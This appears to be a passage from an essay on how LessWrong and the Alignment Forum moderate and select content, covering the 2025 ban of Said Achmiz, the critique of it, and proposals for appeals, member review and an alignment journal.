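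The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors as saying that the wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" constrain what computer scientists can publish. This framing, which is about who has power, would probably get a cool reception on LessWrong unless its author explained how the constraint works and how to check it.

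Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a more practical criticism. Researchers who live, work and publish together can move quickly, but they may mistake agreement within the group for truth, and a few ideas may dominate. The article mentions the Alignment Forum's high bar for membership and quotes the AI professor David Krueger, who had warned on LessWrong that some of the site's past claims made academics think its users were confidently ignorant.

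Its main example of a dominant idea is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations happen inside a model. One prominent critic blamed the surge on Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. This example weakens the case against the Forum's gatekeepers because, by Habryka's own account, the Forum's administrators paid the subject too little attention in 2021. Funders and AI companies seem to have made the subject fashionable without the administrators' help.

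### Criticism that readers and moderators promote

Criticism often scores well, which suggests that selection does not simply protect the community's views. In 2026 *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* scored 401 points on a site whose users are known for forecasting. *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, by Gabriel Alfour, scored 232, and a post accusing Anthropic of overstating the results of a paper scored 288.

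Moderators also promote some criticism. Two of the seven curated posts, those on prediction markets and the misleadingly named theorem, question ideas that LessWrong users have relied on. The moderator who curated the prediction markets post recalled that using such markets to make decisions was one of the first ideas he encountered when he found the community.

Criticism was also prominent in the discussion of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. *Statement of Support for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* complained that the homepage was full of well-written objections and nitpicks, so a visitor couldn't see how many users agreed with the book, and it invited people to declare their support. One user objected that this was close to groupthink and belonged to politics. Another put the chance that AI would take over at about 45% and the chance of extinction if it did at about 30%, which gives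 roughly 14% for extinction by that route. Someone with that view takes the risk very seriously but doesn't accept the book's thesis.

Most of this criticism comes from people who share the community's main concern. They disagree about forecasts, methods or strategy, and much less often about whether advanced AI could be catastrophic. None of the 50 most popular posts has a title that clearly rejects that possibility. This could be because voters dislike such posts, because few good ones exist, or because sceptics publish elsewhere. One user feared that the book promotion would discourage sceptics from joining, which would make the last explanation more likely.

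### Moderators' choices and voters' tastes

A comparison with the Effective Altruism Forum gives some idea of what LessWrong's voters like. An analyst sorted 189 articles published on both sites through the cross-posting feature into six categories and used a regression to estimate how karma on one site related to karma on the other.

| Category | Articles | LessWrong karma for every 100 points on the EA Forum |
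|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 161 |
| AI safety, hypothetical | 71 | 151 |
| AI safety, practical | 31 | 97 |
| AI safety, factual | 32 | 81 |
| "Maximization" outside AI safety | 24 | 43 |
| Other causes | 11 | 35 |

Among AI safety articles with the same EA Forum score, hypothetical ones got nearly twice as much karma on LessWrong as factual ones. This suggests that many LessWrong voters like abstract arguments about AI, whatever the moderators do. One anonymous user had the similar impression that people got much further on the site by defending concerns about existential risk than by dismissing them.

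However, the figures are ratios, so a high number could also mean that EA Forum readers are unusually hard on hypothetical articles. The analyst chose the categories and sorted the articles himself, and his model had no intercept, so it predicted that an article with no karma on one site would have none on the other. Authors also decide which articles to cross-post, and may keep an article off LessWrong if they expect it to do badly there.

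Karma depends on moderators' choices as well as voters' tastes. If moderators put more hypothetical articles on the frontpage, more people would see them and vote for them, and the regression would show a preference that was partly the moderators'. The team could separate the two by studying frontpage decisions, which moderators often make before many votes have come in. Someone who didn't know which posts had reached the frontpage would sort a year's AI posts by framing and grade their clarity. If moderators left 60% of clear posts about present-day harms on personal blogs and only 20% of equally clear posts about future AI, voters couldn't be responsible for the difference.

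## Whether moderators can be held to account

Thousands of people vote on LessWrong, mostly anonymously. Only a few moderators decide what to frontpage, curate or reject, and their names are public, so users can ask them to explain their decisions. It is less clear what users can do when an explanation doesn't satisfy them.

### The argument from taste

In 2025, during a long dispute about how much criticism authors should have to tolerate, Habryka wrote that LessWrong needed its culture "to be driven by someone with taste" who trusted their own judgment. He didn't expect users to agree on most questions of culture, but he thought the people he considered the site's core stakeholders broadly accepted this arrangement and worried more about too little moderation than too much.

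Habryka's reasons are mostly practical. He thought it hopeless to make moderators convince every person harming the site before acting. Fixed rules don't solve the problem either. In an earlier verdict that Habryka reprinted, Raemon observed that the default rules suit well-meaning people who occasionally have a bad day, but work badly on someone who obeys every rule while trying to turn the site into something else. Habryka also thought that every forum excludes nearly all possible positions, so moderators should worry first about whether good discussion is happening at all.

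Critics object that nobody can check a moderator's taste. Readers can examine a claim that a moderator removes as false, but when he removes a comment as bad for the culture, they have to trust him, even if the comment was about his own mistakes. Support from core stakeholders is a weaker check on Habryka than it seems, because he decides who belongs to that group, and people who strongly dislike how he runs the site are more likely to leave it.

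### The case for banning Said Achmiz

Habryka's three-year ban of Said Achmiz in 2025 is the best-documented test of this argument. Said had built GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read LessWrong, and Raemon agreed with a colleague that nobody outside MIRI and Lightcone had done more to keep the site and Yudkowsky's Sequences alive. Raemon also described him as probably "the most-complained-about LW user".

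Habryka described how a typical thread with Said went. Said would post a short question or criticism that made the author look negligent. The author would write a long answer, and Said would call it inadequate. After a few more rounds, somebody would ask what standard Said was applying, and he would reply that he was only discussing the subject and wasn't judging anyone. The author would give up, feeling that many people on LessWrong hated them, and might never post again.

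Habryka guessed that an acceptable answer takes about five times as long to write as a critical comment. If a critic spends an hour writing twenty questions, the author would need about five hours to answer them. The critic can also stop at any time, but an author who stops may seem to have no answer. In a university seminar, people can usually hear whether a question is curious or hostile, and they eventually lose patience with someone who keeps asking pointless ones. Habryka thought this social check failed online, partly because almost nobody except moderators and a few very active users still voted three replies into a thread. He admitted that he didn't look at vote data and wasn't sure about this part.

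He also argued that milder measures had failed:

| Time before the ban | What happened, according to Habryka | Length of the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | A moderator threatened a ban. Said preferred leaving to changing, but did neither | Not given |
| 7 years | Another moderator gave him a long warning | About 32,000 words |
| 6 years | Habryka wrote about 40 comments on why Said's style was corrosive | About 35,000 words |
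| 2 years | Raemon limited him to three comments per post per week for three months | About 64,000 words |
| 1 month | An author barred Said from his posts, and Said and others called the author a coward | About 61,000 words |

One of Habryka's arguments for severe penalties comes from the economics of crime. If an offence is worth *g* to the offender and moderators catch it with probability *p*, the penalty has to exceed *g*/*p* to deter anyone. If the chance of being caught is one in ten, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. Habryka thought veiled aggression was much harder to prove than open insults and so deserved a harsher response. But when an offence is hard to prove, moderators are also more likely to see it where it doesn't exist, so if they follow this formula, they will impose the harshest penalties where they are most likely to be mistaken.

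### The reply

Zack M. Davis answered with *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), a critique of about 18,000 words. He quotes messages from May 2026, so he published it no earlier than that month. Davis discloses that he is Said's friend and collaborator.

Davis mainly argues that the ban contradicts the values Habryka used to introduce it. Habryka had endorsed the principle that "Every individual owns their own judgment of you" and that LessWrong wouldn't accommodate people just because criticism hurt them. He then banned someone largely because of how that person's criticism affected authors. Habryka had also reported that some users valued LessWrong for forcing them to get their arguments together, while others complained that commenters tore apart minor points. Davis thinks a forum can't put that pressure on authors without also getting such comments. He also notes that the people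 complaining didn't say the commenters were wrong.

Davis also re-examined Habryka's examples. In 2018 Benjamin Hoffman had criticised schools for teaching skills that had little to do with students' lives, and for not teaching skills like those people use in time-travel stories. Said quoted the two passages and added only "Hm." Davis reads this as a brief way of making the reasonable point that fantasy is a strange guide to practical education. Later in the thread, Said doubted that Hoffman's explanation of yeast would enable anyone to make decent cider, and cited instructions that supported him. Habryka treated this as insinuation without discussing whether Said was right about cider. He also wrote that Said had done little intellectual work in the rest of the thread, although at the time he had called a 750-word comment by Said there "a great comment".

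Both men seem to be right about this thread. Said was discussing the subject, but Hoffman still ended up so frustrated that he intended to delete similar threads in future. Correct criticism can drive an author away, so moderators can't decide whether to ban someone from the facts about cider alone. But moderators who don't ask whether criticism is correct will tend to remove critics whose points are hard to answer.

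Davis considers the unequal effort irrelevant, because checking a claim is normally easier than producing one. Readers can downvote a bad question, and the author learns something from a good one. He adds that famous authors attract the most critics and nobody thinks less of them for it. This is persuasive for famous authors, but the physics student with 12 karma has no reputation to protect her if she leaves a question unanswered.

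Davis's best practical argument is that authors could already block Said from their own posts, as eight had done, so moderators didn't need to remove him from everyone else's. Habryka replied that Said publicly criticised people who blocked him, which discouraged others from doing the same. Davis reviewed those remarks and thought each was reasonable. In one, for example, Said explained that he could no longer reply in a discussion he had been part of.

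An author needs 2,000 karma to block someone from a frontpage post. At the average of about 13 karma per post that kave reported, that would take roughly 150 posts, not counting karma from comments. Blocking therefore doesn't protect the newcomers who are easiest to drive away. The team could have lowered the threshold, or adopted Raemon's proposal from two years earlier to bar Said from other people's posts while letting him write his own.

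### Whether he drove authors away

Habryka wrote in the announcement that many top authors had named Said as a main reason for not posting. Said had already asked for examples in June 2025, and Habryka had named five people, including himself, and mentioned "dozens of others".

Davis disputes two of the five, the blogger Scott Alexander and the author Jacob Falkovich. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Said and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Habryka replied that he and Alexander had discussed Said around 2019, and Alexander later said that he didn't remember this but basically trusted Habryka. Falkovich wrote in 2018 that his impression of Said had been negative but became positive once he learned that Said was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka thought Falkovich's case was complicated.

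But Davis also found authors who did object. Duncan Sabien had withheld a post from LessWrong because of Said, Elizabeth van Nostrand thought it would be good if Said left, and Trinley Goldenberg thanked the moderators for the ban. Two others disliked Said's comments but didn't call for a ban, and one of them later found that he liked several of the comments.

Readers of Davis's critique were divided too. One recalled threads they had cared about but hardly dared to comment in because of Said. Another had predicted that banning Said would make the site about 5% less valuable to him. A year later he thought the site had become less valuable, but he didn't know how much of this was due to the ban.

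This testimony shows that Said put some authors off, at least one of them enough to withhold a post, but Habryka's list is too unreliable to support his claim that there were dozens. Habryka has said that he would have banned Said even if no prominent author had complained, because he had seen enough himself. Davis answers that if authors were being driven away, we would expect them to complain, so false reports of complaints count against that theory. That seems right, although authors can leave without complaining.

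The team could test the theory with its own records. For authors who had long exchanges with Said, it could compare how often they posted in the year before the ban and the year after. It would also need a control group of authors with similar karma and posting habits whom he had seldom questioned. If the first group's posting didn't rise relative to the second's, the ban probably didn't bring many authors back. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

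### Who decides

A ban stops a person from commenting and voting anywhere on the site, while a decision not to curate a post doesn't restrict the post or its author. Moderators could therefore be wrong to ban Said and still choose posts fairly. They have curated about nine posts by Davis, one of their most persistent critics, which is some evidence of this.

The ban shows who has final authority. Habryka calls LessWrong's traditional arrangement a "unilateral dictatorship" of the head administrator, and he made this decision on his own responsibility. He considered appointing independent judges with fixed terms but decided against it for three reasons. Good judges would be expensive and hard to find. Panel members tend not to try very hard because they rarely have much at stake, whereas his salary and reputation depend on how well LessWrong does. And he thought institutions favor panels mainly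 because a panel's decisions are hard to attack. He would rather users talk to someone who is responsible for the decision and can change his mind on the spot.

The time a panel would take is probably the weakest of these reasons. At 250 words a minute, a judge would need nearly 13 hours to read the four long discussions in the table, and three judges would need about 38 hours in total. Habryka had spent around 100 hours on Said in almost every year since the relaunch, and more than 60 on the announcement. For a case this large, a panel need not have taken more time than he was already spending. His point about incentives is better, since three people with no stake in LessWrong could easily skim the threads and side with whoever seemed more polite.

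But Habryka had a different problem with incentives, because he was judging a case in which he was also a complainant. He had had bad experiences with Said, who had often criticised his moderation. He promised to step away from heated discussions for at least a few days before banning any established user, and to encourage colleagues who disagreed to say so publicly. He also let Said comment under the announcement for two weeks and offered to attach a longer reply to it. These steps make it easier for readers to judge the decision, but nobody else had the power to change it.

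### The existing checks

Habryka says he is comfortable with few checks because people can simply leave, and he asks them to do so loudly. Davis points out that in 2017 Habryka wanted LessWrong to be the single place where this community talked, which would make it hard to leave. The difficulty may depend on the person, since a hobbyist has many other sites to read but an alignment researcher would lose an audience that no other forum offers.

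People who stay have several other options:

| Check | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Curation notices and rejection reasons | Anyone can read why moderators acted | Moderators rarely explain why they passed over a post |
| The moderation page | A history of moderators' comments | Private messages aren't included |
| Chat and email | A direct complaint to the team | The team judges complaints about itself |
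| A critical post | Other users can discuss the decision | It usually stays off the frontpage, and moderators can unlist it |
| Yudkowsky | He could give the head moderator's job to someone else | Habryka himself isn't sure how this would work |
| Lightcone's board | It could replace Habryka as chief executive | It is a drastic remedy for a single bad decision |
| The Alignment Forum's board | Oversight by major alignment organisations | It may no longer be active |

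An earlier dispute shows that outsiders may have to guess whom to believe when they can't see the private messages. A user whose comments the moderators had restricted said nobody had told him that his contributions weren't good enough. A moderator then posted extracts from private messages, one of which said that most people didn't seem to find his comments helpful. This convinced another user who had asked for direct evidence, though the restricted user still thought the messages hadn't made that point.

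The most troubling example concerns criticism of the ban. A user called Sting published a post asking which top authors Said had driven away. Habryka unlisted it, so only people with the link could find it, and turned it into a comment under his announcement. He said merging discussions was routine and a series of new posts would take him another 100 hours. When Davis searched the site's data, he found no other case in which moderators had manually unlisted an established user's personal blogpost against the author's wishes. The post had 48 karma from 19 votes.

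Sting was asking for evidence for one of Habryka's claims, so Habryka was a poor choice to decide how many people saw the question. His workload is a reason for him not to answer, but other users could have discussed the question without him. Still, the question remained readable, and Davis's much longer and angrier critique later stayed up as a separate post. It had positive karma, even though about a dozen people were arguing with Davis in the comments and few were defending him. Critics can evidently publish on LessWrong, but moderators have some control over how prominently their criticism appears.

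Lightcone's board has more formal power than any user. Someone argued that the bylaws let Habryka remove the other directors at will. A reply, apparently from Habryka, quoted a clause that makes every director a member of the corporation, which would mean he doesn't hold that power alone. But Davis identifies one director as Vaniver, who publicly defended the moderators' side and thought the two camps should probably have separate websites. A board that agrees with Habryka can still supervise him, but Said's supporters had little reason to expect it to reverse the ban.

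It isn't clear whether the independent board mentioned in the Alignment Forum's FAQ is still active. No list of its current members, record of its meetings or account of a decision seems to be public. For practical questions, the forum directs people to the LessWrong team's chat and email. Habryka didn't mention the board when he listed who could remove him, but he was writing about LessWrong, which the board may never have covered. The team could settle this by publishing the members' names and the date of their last decision. Until then, there is little reason to count the board as a working check on moderators.

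### How the Effective Altruism Forum does it

The Effective Altruism Forum has put more of its policy in writing than LessWrong has. In *Moderation and Content*, the Centre for Effective Altruism promises that the forum's moderators won't filter posts by the cause they favour, such as global poverty or AI risk. The document links to a public log of moderators' comments and an anonymous feedback form.

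The policy is most specific about the organisation's introductory materials. About a third of these cover general principles. Of the rest, roughly 50% concerns existential risk, 20% global development, 15% animal welfare and 15% other causes. The organisation says it tries to represent the views of people heavily involved in the movement and gives little weight to its own staff's opinions. These figures don't apply to the forum's posts, but a critic can count the pages to check whether the organisation has met its target, which nobody can do with a standard like "instructive, or otherwise important".

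The forum's homepage rules can be equally precise. According to the EA Forum's *How to use the Forum*, posts about the community start with a weighting of −25, so they need a lot of upvotes to appear on the homepage. This probably hides some criticism of the people in charge, much as LessWrong's frontpage criteria do. But users know the size of the penalty and can switch it off for themselves.

Users can also appeal a decision anonymously, on their own behalf or someone else's. The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* listed five moderators and six advisers as of August 2025, and said the team was working on a process for someone outside the moderation team to review every appeal. If this works, appeals will go to someone who didn't make the original decision, which doesn't happen on LessWrong. The process would also take much less work to run than a court, because the reviewer would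 see only disputed cases.

Mistakes are also easier to spot with the forum's automatic AI labels than with LessWrong's automatic rejections, because a wrongly labelled post stays visible to readers. The labels take little staff time, but they leave more of the sorting to readers.

A written policy is of little use if nobody knows about it. Several months after the Centre for Effective Altruism published an explanation of how it chose content, some users asked it for one. The organisation's former head said it was his fault for not publicising the page.

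### The planned alignment journal

The planned journal for alignment research would separate powers that LessWrong combines. According to *The Alignment Journal*, two managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run operations at first but defer to a board of senior editors on scholarly decisions. A senior editor usually appoints another editor to handle each paper, and an author who thinks an editor has treated her unfairly can appeal to the full board.

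The planners also want to pay and name reviewers. *An Alignment Journal* proposes that each accepted paper come with a short guide in which a reviewer explains whom the paper is for, what it contributes and where to be cautious. The guide would resemble a curation notice but would follow a full review. The planners promise to publish the journal's turnaround times, reviewer workload and author satisfaction. Outsiders can learn less than this about the Alignment Forum's review queue.

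All this costs money, and the planners acknowledge that their philanthropic funders will influence the journal. Riedel hopes to find many different funders so that it never depends on a biased one. He mentions *Quantum*, a physics journal that relies on volunteers, charges authors about $700 and readily waives the fee. As he understands it, *Quantum* hasn't been overrun with careless AI text because its editors reject poor submissions before review.

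That last step is much like a LessWrong moderator's quick look at a first post, so a journal can also reject work too hastily. It also can't replace a forum, because it will start with foundational research and few people would put a half-formed idea or a two-paragraph objection through peer review. Its planners warn that it could become a "status-chasing bottleneck", which is close to what critics say about the Alignment Forum. But they have said they will continue only if the community's feedback is positive, and LessWrong's team has made no comparable promise.

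### Review by members and a channel for newcomers

One proposal is for Alignment Forum members to help review submissions. Suppose the forum receives ten a week (an invented number) and two members spend half an hour on each. That makes 20 reviews, or ten hours of work, a week. If 50 members share the work, each does one review every two and a half weeks. If only five take part, each has to do four a week, and they will probably soon stop. Since a few members did almost all the promoting in 2021, the second case is more realistic unless the team pays reviewers or makes reviewing a condition of membership.

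Member review would help most with subjects the administrators don't follow. In 2021, one interpretability specialist among the reviewers could have told Habryka how Hase's record compared with others' in the field. Member review would do less to make the administrators accountable, because they choose the members. Reviewers in a small field will also often know or compete with the author, so the Forum would need to tell authors who reviewed their work, or at least have an administrator check for conflicts of interest.

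The other proposal is Hase's separate channel for new posters. Habryka's worry about splitting a small audience is a good objection to a separate website, but the channel could be another view of the shared database, with every post still on LessWrong. A more serious risk is that nobody would read it, because members have little time and many of them joined the Forum to avoid unfiltered posts by newcomers.

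The team could start with a small version, giving members an optional list of submissions that administrators had rejected in the past six months and leaving out authors who didn't want to be included. Members can already promote any of these posts from LessWrong, so the list would need hardly any new rules. If it contained 100 posts and members promoted ten, the administrators would have a rough minimum for how many good posts they had missed. If members promoted none, the team could check how many members had opened the posts before concluding that the rejections were right.
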